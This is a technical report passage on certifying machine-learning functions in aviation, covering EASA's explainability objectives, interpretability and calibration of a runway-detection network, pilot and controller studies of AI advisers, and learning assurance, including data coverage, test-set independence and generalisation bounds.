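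How faithful an explanation must be also depends on who will read it. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) observes that many commentators, especially in cognitive science, accept an explanation as useful if it matches the decisions, even if it isn't the "one true" account. Such an explanation may be enough to help someone remember how a system usually behaves, but it is a weak basis for certification because it can match every decision the engineers checked and still be wrong about the next one.

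### A landing network examined from the inside

The most relevant experiment for the landing guidance is in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, by Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's internal calculations represent. The researchers consider a complete account of a large network out of reach for now. Their more modest test is whether the network represents the runway separately from the style of the image, and whether its answers depend mostly on the runway.

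#### The model

A vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches, was trained to find the four corners of a runway. It divides each 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches and produces a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, for each patch.

The last step is deliberately simple. For each corner, the software gives every patch a score based on its embedding and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then averages the positions of the patch centres using those weights:

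corner position = Σ (weight of patch × centre of patch)

This step has only about 1,500 adjustable numbers, too few to encode much information about runways. Any substantial information about them must be in the embeddings, so the researchers looked for it there.

The images came from LARDv2, a collection made with a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite image services. The median error on the test images was 1.91 pixels. The mean was higher, at 4.39, because a minority of difficult images had very large errors. The researchers consider the median usually acceptable but note that errors above two pixels may make the estimated aircraft position wrong by hundreds of metres.

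#### The method

A single number in an embedding rarely has a clear meaning. The researchers assumed instead that each recognisable feature corresponds to a direction in the 384-dimensional space, that is, a particular combination of the numbers. They used an algorithm called K-SVD to find 512 such directions, which they call atoms, and described each embedding as a combination of no more than eight:

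embedding ≈ x₁ × atom₁ + x₂ × atom₂ + … + x₈ × atom₈

These descriptions captured more than 90% of the variation in a sample of embeddings that they had held back.

They then sorted the atoms into "contentful" and "stylistic" ones by comparing how often each was active in the four image sources. An atom active in 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of patches would probably represent something all the sources share, such as a runway edge. If the figures were 18%, 1%, 1% and 0%, it would more likely represent the look of one source. For each atom, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their mean, which gives about 0.14 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. They called the half of the atoms with the lower values contentful.

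Finally, they estimated how much the corner positions depended on each atom. They multiplied the atom's average activity by how strongly the last step responded to the atom.

#### The results

Contentful atoms accounted for 82% of the total score, averaged over five training runs. The researchers again used the maximally activating inputs method, displaying the patches that most strongly activated a few atoms. The contentful atoms responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and the stylistic atoms to textures and rendering artefacts. A certification specialist could look at these patches without understanding the mathematics.

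The team also built a runtime monitor that rejects the result if too few of the expected atoms are active. It needed only 34 of the 512 atoms. The researchers tested it on normal images and on images cropped to exclude all four runway corners. Given one image of each type, the monitor would rank the normal one higher about 96% of the time.

#### The limits

The researchers repeated the experiment with a network that they had trained from scratch. Its median error was much worse, at 3.19 pixels, but its score for contentful atoms was 80%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 82%. An authority therefore can't use the score to tell which of the two networks is more accurate, which makes the 82% less reassuring.

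The researchers split the atoms at the median, so half of them count as contentful no matter what the network has learned. The labels also depend on the four image sources. If all four show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky will look contentful, as the researchers acknowledge.

They also haven't yet done the most direct test of faithfulness, which is to remove individual atoms and see whether the corners move as the scores predict. The monitor's test was fairly easy, because an image with no runway corners is an obvious one to reject. The dangerous case is an image in which the runway is visible but the network puts it in the wrong place.

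The study covers one task and one type of network. Before such evidence could support certification, the researchers want a formal specification of which atoms should be contentful, an analysis of how much of the network's behaviour the atoms cover, and a check that the results hold when the network is retrained. The specification would probably help an authority most, because the applicant would have to say in advance what the network should depend on.

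### Confidence levels and calibration

EXP-04 calls for an indication of confidence, which is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, out of 1,000 runway detections with a stated confidence of 95%, about 950 should be correct. For a corner position, the system might give a range instead, and a 95% range should contain the true corner about 95% of the time.

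Networks often calculate confidence from internal scores, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that the result is calibrated. A common formula turns scores of 4 for "runway" and 1 for "no runway" into a confidence of 95%. If training doubled both scores, the network would give the same answers with the same accuracy, but its confidence would be 99.8%.

An unfamiliar image can make this worse. In the Stanford network, the patch weights always add up to one, so the calculation returns four corners even for an image without a runway. Valentin and colleagues point out that an image can look valid and produce a numerically confident output even when the features the network normally relies on are missing, and their monitor is meant to catch such cases.

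Engineers can measure calibration on images that they did not use for training, and rescale the confidence if it is too high or too low. But good calibration on average can hide a problem in particular conditions. Suppose the network states 95% confidence for all of these images:

| Conditions | Images | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ground | 900 | 873 | 97% |
| Snow | 100 | 77 | 77% |
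| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The network is perfectly calibrated overall but badly overconfident over snow, so for an airline in northern Norway it would be much less reliable than the stated figure suggests. The applicant therefore needs to check calibration separately for each important condition, and again if conditions in service differ from those in the test data.

High confidence levels also take a lot of data to check. If the network's stated confidence is 99.99%, engineers should expect about five errors in 50,000 independent images, which is barely enough to tell whether that figure is accurate.

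EXP-04 does not mention calibration. In its guidance on surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slower engineering simulations, EASA describes calibration as important for quantifying uncertainty. An authority could reasonably ask for evidence of calibration for a landing system too.

### Do explanations count as evidence?

Vinuesa and colleagues want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They compare explanations to a structural inspection, which shows why a structure holds up as well as whether it has so far. They would check explanations against known physics, watch how they change under unusual conditions, and treat inconsistent ones as a sign of uncertainty. Valentin and colleagues similarly argue that good test results alone can't readily show whether a network has learned what a runway is or only a coincidental pattern in the images.

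The opposing view is that explanations persuade people without proving anything, and that certification should depend on measured performance. The performance thresholds in the draft industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, partly reflect this view. The certification specialists on the 2025 panel also leaned towards it, giving more weight to a system's behaviour than to its inner workings.

This view has some merit because explanations don't come with an error rate. Suppose a reviewer examines saliency maps for 300 randomly chosen images and would recognise a particular fault every time. If the fault affects 1% of images, there is still about a 5% chance that none of the 300 contains it and the reviewer finds nothing wrong. A safety assessment needs fault rates far below 1%. As Vinuesa and colleagues accept, even faithful explanations are useless if regulators and engineers can't interpret them.

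But performance figures also have difficulty with rare faults, and explanations can help engineers search for them more efficiently. If a map shows that the network relies on the road, engineers can collect images of runways with and without roads and measure the difference. The authority can then judge the test result without trusting the map. A map that looks fine is much weaker evidence, because a faulty network can produce one in many ways.

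Investigators need explanations more than certifiers do. After an accident, they have to find out what went wrong in that one case and whether it could happen again. Knowing that the network is right 99.9% of the time doesn't help them much with this. They need the recorded data and a reliable way to analyse it.

EASA considers explainability "impractical" unless learning assurance has first established confidence in the system's performance and intended behaviour. But it also asks for explanations, because it accepts that learning assurance may not reveal enough about the inner design of a complex model such as a neural network. Under this guidance, a manufacturer could not use convincing saliency maps to make up for poor test data. Even with excellent test data, it would still have to document how its engineers looked for bias and unintended behaviour inside the network.

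## Explanations for pilots and controllers

EASA's objectives for end users, EXP-10 to EXP-19, deal more with the wording, timing and amount of detail in explanations than with the model's inner workings, because a pilot or controller mainly has to decide whether to act on an output.

### The ten objectives

Under EXP-10, the applicant should work out how much explanation each output that matters to the user's task needs. For example, a distance to the runway may need no explanation, but a recommended airport needs at least a reason.

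EXP-11 requires the explanation to be clear and unambiguous. The user must be able to perceive it correctly, understand it during the task and act on it. A red cell in a table would fail this requirement if some pilots read it as "forbidden" and others as "check this".

EXP-12 requires explanations to be relevant, meaning that the user can judge from them whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests that an explanation could include the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, its reasoning, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the sources of its data. Sources matter in a cockpit with two pilots, for example, because both need to use the same weather information.

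Under EXP-13, the applicant sets how much detail an explanation gives, which EASA calls the level of abstraction. The choice depends on the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust in the system. Under EXP-14, users should be able to adjust the detail themselves if the system allows customisation.

EASA asks the applicant to define when each explanation appears (EXP-15) and to let the user request more (EXP-16). If a system can lower the landing gear, EASA wants the crew to know before it does so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, the explanation may come afterwards. EASA also counts training as advance explanation, since a pilot who has learned how a system works can often infer why it did something.

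Under objective EXP-17, the applicant should ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA suggests means of compliance for most of these objectives, but none for this one.

The last two objectives concern monitors, which check whether the inputs are within the operational design domain (ODD) and whether confidence is high enough. EXP-18 requires training and instructions to include procedures for handling the monitors' outputs. Without a procedure, each pilot who saw a "low confidence" caption would have to decide how to respond. EXP-19 requires the system to inform the user of unsafe operating conditions early enough for the user to act.

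### How the need changes with the AI level

EASA expects users to need more explanation as the system takes over more of the work, up to the point where no user is involved. The examples in the table come from EASA.

| Level | Example | What the end user needs explained | Human-factors guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | A display that makes nearby traffic easier to spot | Nothing beyond what existing equipment provides | Existing rules, such as CS 25.1302 for cockpits |
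| 1B | An assistant that proposes a diversion or a route | Enough to judge the proposal and use it | New design principles for explanations |
| 2A | An assistant that configures the aircraft for the approach | Enough to cooperate, with feedback on what the system has done | Existing guidance, adapted, plus criteria for dividing tasks |
| 2B | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to discuss options and agree on a plan | As for 2A, with a larger change in how people and system interact |
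| 3A | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override a decision when necessary | More guidance on top of Level 2 |
| 3B | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no end user | None for operation |

CS 25.1302, EASA's specification for cockpit design on large aeroplanes, requires a design that helps crews avoid mistakes and manage the ones they still make. Air traffic control has no equivalent. The European regulation on air traffic services covers subjects such as stress and fatigue, but it doesn't require anyone to account for human factors in the design of new equipment. EASA refers applicants to existing guidance from the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol and the research programme SESAR, so suppliers of controllers' tools have objectives to meet but no design rule.

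### What a diversion assistant should show

Pilots divert when they can't or shouldn't continue to the planned destination. They have to compare weather, runways, fuel and distance for several airports, often while dealing with the problem that caused the diversion. *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* (Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz) suggests that gathering facts automatically would be particularly useful when a pilot flies alone. Eighteen pilots tried an adviser designed by Ternus (2024) in an Airbus A320 simulator and were willing to use it.

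Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested a similar assistant in *Beyond Recommendations*. In one of their scenarios, an airliner is flying from Tenerife to Munich when a passenger appears to have a heart attack over the sea, about halfway to the European mainland. Casablanca is about ten minutes closer than Faro in Portugal, but many European pilots would rather land in Europe.

Useful explanation starts before the decision, in training, where pilots learn which factors the assistant uses and which it doesn't. During normal flight, the assistant can mark possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway. Pilots already keep a backup airport in mind, and these hints help them choose one. In the study, pilots who saw hints before receiving a recommendation decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots who received only the recommendation, though the difference could be due to chance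 (p = 0.073).

When a pilot deciding where to divert selects "medical emergency", the display might show: "Casablanca. Nearest suitable airport, 10 minutes closer than Faro. Weather and runway acceptable. Hospital quality not considered." The pilot can read this in a few seconds and see the goal, the deciding factor and the most important omission.

The pilot doesn't immediately need much else, such as the weight of each factor, the full ranking or a description of the training data. The pilot also doesn't need to know that visibility is normal, and one of the study's participants complained about this kind of redundant information. But the assistant should never leave out a fact that undermines its advice. If its weather report for Casablanca is three hours old, that belongs on the first line. If a monitor detects that the situation is outside the ODD, EXP-19 applies, and the procedure required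 by EXP-18 might be for the crew to ignore the ranking and ask air traffic control.

Once the aircraft is on its way, the pilot can ask why Faro ranked lower and see the comparison. More detailed records are useful in a debriefing. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a debriefing tool that lets controllers replay, step by step, how the software detected a conflict between aircraft and chose a solution. Its designers consider this much detail essential for validation but an unnecessary burden in routine work.

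### Experiments with pilots and controllers

Zhang and colleagues gave 32 airline pilots three emergencies in a desktop flight simulator. Each pilot used one of four versions of the assistant. In the last scenario, Hamburg airport closes about an hour before landing and the assistant recommends Hanover. That looks sensible, but many other flights bound for Hamburg will go there too, and the assistant has no traffic data. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering traffic:

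| Version | In normal flight | In the emergency | Chose Hanover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Airport data only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Up to three recommended airports, with coloured highlights | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | Coloured highlights | Highlights adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Coloured highlights | Recommended airports, with highlights | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the first two versions was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and its true size is very uncertain because each group had just eight pilots.

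The software gave its explanation as highlights, with yellow marking a criterion that an airport barely met and red marking one that it failed. The highlights may have helped to put pilots off Berlin, a good alternative whose slightly wet runway the software marked in red. Many pilots considered the wetness harmless but found the red hard to ignore, and one said the red was why they had looked at Hanover.

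The researchers had also told every pilot that the AI used only the information in the table. Most of the pilots who received recommendations still overlooked the traffic. Airline training is much more thorough than a short briefing, but the result suggests that pilots may not think of a limitation when it matters, even if it was explained beforehand.

The experiment can't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of recommendations, because every version with recommendations also had highlights. The assistant used a hand-tuned scoring formula instead of a trained model, but the formula had so many criteria that the pilots could hardly have worked out how it reached its results either. In the first scenario, an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those without.

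In the interviews, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the assistant took into account, for example whether its fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three wondered why it had made a particular recommendation. Much research on explainable AI aims to explain particular recommendations, but precise column headings would have helped most of these pilots more.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) compared the same advice with and without an explanation. Eleven experienced controllers and ten students in Toulouse saw an algorithm's solutions to conflicts between aircraft. The algorithm tries many routes and keeps improving the best ones. In one condition, participants saw only the proposed routes, the instructions to give and the minimum distance between the aircraft. In the other, they also saw a heatmap of the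 routes the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. The heatmap let a controller see whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right.

The heatmap reduced mental workload, which the researchers estimated from the controllers' brain activity. It also made them somewhat more willing to use the tool (p = 0.048), but had no detectable effect on how much they thought the tool would improve their work (p = 0.62). In interviews, the experienced controllers preferred the version without the heatmap. They worried that it would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants thought it more useful for training and planning than for live traffic. Controllers also worried about AI more generally, including over-reliance and loss of skills.

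The measured drop in workload and the experts' complaints could both be valid, since a heatmap can make one conflict easier to understand and still get in the way when a controller is watching twenty aircraft. The experiment measured brain activity and opinions, so it doesn't establish whether controllers made better decisions with the heatmap.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, gives no numbers but describes in more detail how controllers use an explanation. UK controllers were asked to think aloud while two programs, Hawk and Falcon, directed simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time, while Falcon plans for all the aircraft together. Both programs' displays marked the "relevant" aircraft, meaning those that limited what the program could safely do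 with the selected one, and Falcon's also showed its plans.

This helped the controllers diagnose mistakes. For example, they noticed that Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was catching up with it, although the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". Falcon's fuller display was harder to follow, with "a lot to interpret", according to one comment. The controllers often judged both programs to be below professional standards, and their trust fell when they saw a program repeat a mistake.

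### Misplaced trust and overload

These results support the main objection to explaining AI to end users, which is that an explanation can make people trust a wrong answer or take up attention they can't spare. In their review of earlier research, Zhang and colleagues report that explanations tend to make people, even experts, trust the system blindly, apparently because they don't think hard about what the explanation contains. Showing the system's confidence has worked better, but only if the confidence figures are well calibrated.

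EASA accepts part of the objection. A detailed explanation can give the best understanding, but it takes mental effort and may slow the crew in a critical situation, while a very short one may leave them confused. The applicant therefore has to balance detail against the effort of following it. This is a good answer to the problem of overload, and it fits the experienced controllers' complaints about the heatmap.

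EXP-13 does less to address misplaced trust. The recommendation of Hanover misled pilots because it left out traffic, and a shorter version would have left it out too. EXP-13 could even make the problem worse. EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept fewer details, but pilots who trust the assistant too much have the greatest need to see its limitations. An applicant would do better to vary the detail with time pressure and expertise, and to keep the important limitations on the display for everyone.

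Too little trust is also harmful. EASA told Asia-Pacific regulators that people may under-trust a system's outputs as well as over-trust them. In the heart attack scenario, some pilots said that many of their colleagues are biased against diverting to Africa, and that the bias was unwarranted here. A pilot who rejected Casablanca for that reason would add ten minutes to the passenger's journey to hospital. A good explanation should increase trust in this case and reduce it in the Hanover case. If an applicant shows only that explanations make pilots trust the assistant more, that is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are good.

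Some of the pilots suggested that the assistant should withhold its recommendation until they had formed their own view. One compared this to a captain who lets the first officer speak first. Earlier research found that such delays reduce over-reliance but annoy users. A delay would also be hard to justify when a passenger needs a hospital.

Explaining an output does not make it useful if nobody needs it. SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) includes the UK authority's review of a tool that warns pilots in text when their approach to the runway is likely to become unstable. Pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise an unstable approach themselves and know how to correct it.

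### What an applicant could file

Since EASA offers no method for EXP-17, the applicant and the authority would have to agree on one. For the diversion assistant, a reasonable file might contain:

- a list of the outputs, with the question each explanation answers and the factors the software ignores
- tests that the stated reason is the real one, such as removing the crosswind that supposedly ruled out an airport and checking that the airport moves up the ranking
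- checks that the values on the display are current and come from the stated source
- simulator trials in which the assistant is sometimes right, sometimes wrong for a visible reason and sometimes wrong for a reason outside its data, with a comparison group that sees no explanations
- results showing whether crews noticed the monitors' warnings and followed the procedures

The trials should also measure decision time and workload. For a controllers' tool, the UK authority's reviewers suggested the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate how demanding a task was. They also noted that the tool showed no confidence intervals, which could limit controllers' trust.

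The applicant should report pilots' decisions separately for right and wrong recommendations. Suppose the assistant is right in 90 cases out of 100, so pilots who accept every recommendation make 90 good decisions. If an explanation leads them to reject five of the ten wrong recommendations and choose well instead, but also to reject ten of the 90 right ones and choose badly, they make 80 + 5 = 85 good decisions, even though they catch half of the assistant's mistakes. Whether that is an improvement depends on how dangerous each kind of error is, which the safety assessment would have to determine.

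Such trials are hard to score because most diversions have no single correct answer. Before their main study, Zhang and colleagues asked four pilots about the heart attack scenario, who favoured Faro or a return to Tenerife. In the main study, 31 of 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including all but one of those without AI. An applicant who had used the first group's opinion as the correct answer would have marked nearly all of them wrong.

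Trials are also too small to give much confidence about rare errors. If 30 pilots each face one wrong recommendation and all reject it, the true acceptance rate could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

A 90-minute session also doesn't reproduce months of use. Pilots in a trial expect something to go wrong, whereas a pilot who has seen the assistant give good advice 200 times may stop reading the explanations. An applicant could submit data from service later, but the authority has to decide on certification before it has any.

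A model with readable logic would make it easier for engineers to show that the stated reason for a recommendation is the real one. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* compares neural networks with learning classifier systems, which learn sets of if-then rules, for choosing an emergency airport. The researchers surveyed professional pilots about their preferences and expanded the answers into 7,140 labelled scenarios. With a rule-based model, the assistant can display the rule that produced its recommendation. Engineers would still need trials to find out whether a pilot who reads "nearest airport with a long enough runway" remembers to ask about the traffic.

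## Evidence from data and testing

Explanations supplement what EASA calls learning assurance, the planned steps for finding and correcting errors in the data, the training and the finished model. Learning assurance should also show that the model generalises, meaning it performs about as well on new inputs as on the ones engineers used to develop it.

Much of the method comes from EASA's joint projects with Daedalean. The first, "Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks" (CoDANN), began in July 2019, lasted ten months and used Daedalean's visual landing system as its example. EASA published the report in 2020. A second project ran until May 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) uses a different example, a network that spots other aircraft, and covers topics the first project left out, such as moving a trained network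 to flight hardware.

The FAA then tried the same method on the landing system. According to Daedalean, the project included flight tests and led to a 140-page FAA report in 2022. It aimed to find out whether the European process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's rules and to assess visual landing guidance as a low-risk backup to other navigation equipment. Future Transport-News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance* adds that the FAA wanted experience with a specific example to inform its policy.

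### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. They work down the left side from aircraft requirements to code, then up the right side, testing the code, the system and the aircraft. The CoDANN project added a second V for learning, making a W. Engineers work down through data and training, up to verify the trained model, down again to convert it for the aircraft's computer, and up again to verify the converted version.

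For the landing guidance, the steps and their evidence would look roughly like this:

| Step | What the engineers do | What the authority can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Define the conditions in which the network must find the runway, and how good the data must be | The learning assurance plan, the operational design domain (ODD), the data requirements and the review of all three |
| Data management | Collect, label and clean the images, then divide them into training, validation and test sets | Sources, labelling rules, and a trail from each data set back to the original images |
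| Learning process management | Choose the type of network, the cost function and the acceptable errors | Reasons for the choices, and an estimate of how much worse the network could do in service |
| Training | Adjust the weights and compare versions on the validation set | Training curves, validation results, and evidence that a repeat of the training gives a similar network |
| Learning process verification | Test the chosen network on normal, disturbed and adverse images | Test results, an analysis of the errors, and a full description of the network |
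| Implementation | Convert the network for the aircraft's computer | A list of every change and its effect, plus ordinary software and hardware evidence |
| Verification on the aircraft's computer | Repeat the tests there, with the real camera connected | Both sets of results, with any differences explained |
| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data and tests covered the whole ODD | Coverage analyses |
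| Requirements verification | Test the guidance as part of the complete system | A result for every requirement |

In practice the work is less orderly, because engineers may go back to the training settings or the data after a poor test result. EASA therefore wants the applicant to keep the data sets and the tools that transformed them under the same version control as software. An inspector could then ask the applicant to rebuild the training set from the original images, which is a stronger check than reading a description of it.

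An applicant may also start from a network that somebody else has trained. EASA lets the applicant rely on the supplier's documents for much of the training evidence, but the applicant must still build its own test set and deactivate any functions it doesn't need. If the documents are inadequate, the objectives they were supposed to cover apply in full.

### Defining the operating conditions

EASA separates the operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system, from the ODD, which describes them for the AI/ML constituent. The landing guidance might have an operational domain of daylight, visibility above five kilometres and paved runways. Its ODD would add conditions that affect the network, such as image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

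The ODD can be narrower than the operational domain. For example, the aircraft might be allowed to land in light rain while the network is designed only for dry weather, so the rest of the system has to handle the rain. The range of one parameter can also depend on the value of another. On a normal approach, an aeroplane is about 160 metres above the ground three kilometres from touchdown and about 50 metres above it at one kilometre. The ODD therefore needs a band of heights around the normal one at each distance, and can leave out combinations that no sensible approach would include.

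EASA doesn't prescribe a format for documenting the operational design domain (ODD). Werner and colleagues propose a table of parameters with their ranges and distributions, derived step by step from a description of how people will use the system. When they tried this on a collision-avoidance system, the resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use.

More detail helps, but it can't show that the list is complete. If nobody thinks of a mountain's shadow falling across the runway, the data may contain no such images, and every later check against the ODD will still pass. EASA's main safeguard is a review by specialists in the system and in machine learning, and this review depends on their experience.

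### Complete and representative data

A data set is complete if it covers the whole ODD, and representative if it contains the various conditions in the right proportions. EASA expects all three data sets to be complete and representative.

Engineers can check completeness by dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the images in each. With ten ranges of distance, six of sideways position, five kinds of weather and four times of day, there are 10 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 1,200 boxes. A collection of 300,000 images averages 250 per box, but the count might show that the box for snow at dusk, far out and left of the centreline, is empty.

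Covering every combination of ranges becomes impossible as the number of parameters grows. Twenty parameters with five ranges each give 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. EASA instead asks applicants to evaluate performance over all pairs of parameters. Twenty parameters form 190 pairs with 25 combinations each, so engineers have to cover only 4,750 combinations. Pairwise testing could still miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as snow, a low sun and a narrow runway.

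For representativeness, engineers can use ordinary statistical tests. Suppose that 70% of approaches at the intended airports are in clear weather, 20% in haze and 10% over snow. A data set of 1,000 approaches contains 740, 200 and 60. A chi-square test squares each difference from the expected count, divides it by that count, and adds up the results:

40²/700 + 0²/200 + 40²/100 ≈ 18.3

If the proportions were right, random sampling would produce a value above 6 only about 5% of the time, so the engineers should conclude that the data set has too little snow.

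Matching the proportions exactly can leave too few rare cases for the network to learn from, so developers have to amplify them, which makes the data less representative. EASA's *MLEAP*, which summarises a two-year research project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, describes this as a necessary trade-off. Developers can correct the test results afterwards by weighting them, but only if they know the real proportions. Suppose a network misses the runway on 0.1% of clear approaches and 2% of snowy ones, and half of the test approaches are snowy. The raw result is about 1%. If only 5% of real approaches are snowy, the correct figure is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%.

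Images are harder to check than weather records because nobody can list every possible background. The first CoDANN project suggested a "distribution discriminator", a function that estimates how likely a data set is to have come from the intended conditions. It must give high values for suitable data and low values for unsuitable data, and engineers can test both without labelling any images. But they have to choose the unsuitable examples, and a discriminator that rejects pictures of cities may still accept a runway seen through a dirty lens.

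The MLEAP researchers reviewed more than 80 publications and tools and identified over 15 factors that affect the completeness and representativeness of data. They then tried the most promising methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing controllers' speech, finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The methods gave useful information about tables and images, but not about numerical representations of speech. No method isolated any of the factors, and experts had to interpret every result. An authority should therefore be suspicious of an applicant who reports completeness as a single score.

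Labeling errors can limit the evidence too. If the people marking the runways make a mistake in one image in 100, a perfect network would appear to be wrong 1% of the time. Engineers can't measure a much lower error rate until they have corrected the labels, so they need to check those in the test set especially carefully.

### Keeping the test set independent

Engineers use the validation set repeatedly to compare versions of the network, and save the test set for the end. If they chose the version with the best test result, luck would probably have raised its score a little. Cima and colleagues correct the first CoDANN report because its wording could suggest that the test set is part of the cycle of training and validation. They accept evaluating several models on the same test set, but only under careful control.

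EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a poor test result may invalidate the test set. The applicant would then need a new one, which for the landing guidance could mean more flights. This gives applicants an incentive to call a change minor and keep the old test images, so the authority should ask how many times the engineers have used the test set.

For safety-related applications, EASA says the test set should share no data points with the training and validation sets. If engineers take this rule literally, it isn't strict enough for video. Two images recorded a tenth of a second apart are different data points, but they look almost identical. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the test partly measures what the model has memorized. It is safer to keep all images from the same landing approach in one set, or better still, to reserve some airports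 for testing only.

EASA also wants to know how much the result depends on the particular training data. Engineers can check this by training the network several times on different samples of the data. If the versions miss between 0.9% and 1.1% of runways, the process is fairly stable. With a range of 0.3% to 3%, the applicant may have submitted a version that did well by chance, and a later update could be much worse.

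### How many landings without a failure?

Suppose the guidance completes n landings without a failure. If the landings are independent and the true probability of failure on each one is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, engineers can rule out any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁵ per landing, the applicant needs about 300,000 landings without a failure. For 10⁻⁹ the number is about 3 billion.

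A fleet of 500 airliners, each landing four times a day, could record what the guidance would have displayed without showing it to the pilots. The fleet would reach 300,000 landings in 150 days and 3 billion in about 4,100 years. If the guidance failed once during the shorter trial, the applicant would need about 474,000 landings in total to support the same claim. If engineers retrained the network to fix the fault, the count would, strictly speaking, have to start again, because the new network might fail elsewhere.

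If flights last about an hour, 10⁻⁵ corresponds to the limit for major failures and 10⁻⁹ to the limit for catastrophic ones. Testing alone could therefore plausibly support a function at DAL C but not at DAL A. This conclusion fits EASA's initial limit on criticality, although EASA gave other reasons for that limit.

Simulation can make up for the shortage of real landings. At 1,000 simulated landings a second, a computing centre would finish 3 billion in five weeks. But the result would apply to the simulator, and real landings may differ. If the simulated snow reflects too little light, every snowy landing will contain that error, and running more of them will not reveal it.

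### Limits on the generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error rate on the development data and its true error rate in service. EASA asks applicants for a generalisation bound, which is a numerical limit on this gap.

If engineers finalize a network before they see the data and then test it on n independent samples, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. This bound does not hold for the training data, because the learning algorithm selected the network for its performance on them.

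The classical solution is to require the limit to hold for every network that the algorithm could have chosen. If there are |H| of these, the probability that at least one breaks the limit is at most |H| times as large. Setting this probability equal to a small value δ and solving for the gap gives

ε = √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With a million training samples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a bound of √(22.2 million / 2 million), or about 3.3. Error rates can't differ by more than 1, so this bound provides no information. To reduce it to 0.01, the applicant would need about 111 billion independent samples.

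A tighter bound has to use more information than the number of weights. One option is compression. If engineers can describe the trained network in far fewer bits, using a scheme they chose before seeing the data, they can replace |H| with the number of networks that such a short description could specify. The table shows the effect for a million samples:

| Possible networks | Largest gap at 95% confidence |
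|---|---|
| Any setting of a million 32-bit weights | 333 percentage points (no information) |
| Any network described in 100,000 bits | 19 percentage points |
| Any network described in 1,000 bits | 1.9 percentage points |
| One network, fixed before the test | 0.14 percentage points |

Engineers must either deploy the compressed network or show separately that the original behaves the same way. Other approaches use properties of the data or the learning algorithm, or measure the size of the weights. These need care, because the MLEAP researchers found that some measures based on weight size give better values to networks that generalise worse. When they applied bounds to aviation tasks, the results were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep networks.

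The last row shows the value of an untouched test set. The number of weights no longer matters, because nobody used the test images to choose the network. EASA accepts this approach while better theory is lacking, but notes that it requires a large test set in addition to the training data.

This result assumes that the data met in service will resemble the test set. Like good calibration, it is also an average that can hide a problem in particular conditions. EASA therefore asks applicants to find the parts of the ODD where errors are concentrated and either improve the network there or restrict its use.

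### Stability and robustness

EASA distinguishes stability, which concerns small disturbances in normal operation, from robustness, which concerns adverse conditions. International standards for AI tend to use "robustness" for both, so an authority needs to check which meaning a supplier's test report uses.

To test the landing network's stability, engineers could take several thousand test images, add a little camera noise or change the brightness by 5%, and measure how far the estimated runway corners move. They would choose disturbances that match the real camera and repeat the tests across the ODD, including its edges. EASA also wants them to vary the training, for example by changing some labels or the random starting weights, to see whether the algorithm still produces a similar network.

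Robustness tests would add difficult cases such as fog and snow, images from outside the operational design domain, and adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to cause a mistake. Engineers can add the adversarial images they find to the training data and retrain the network. They then need new ones for the next test, because success on the old ones may only show that the network has learned those examples.

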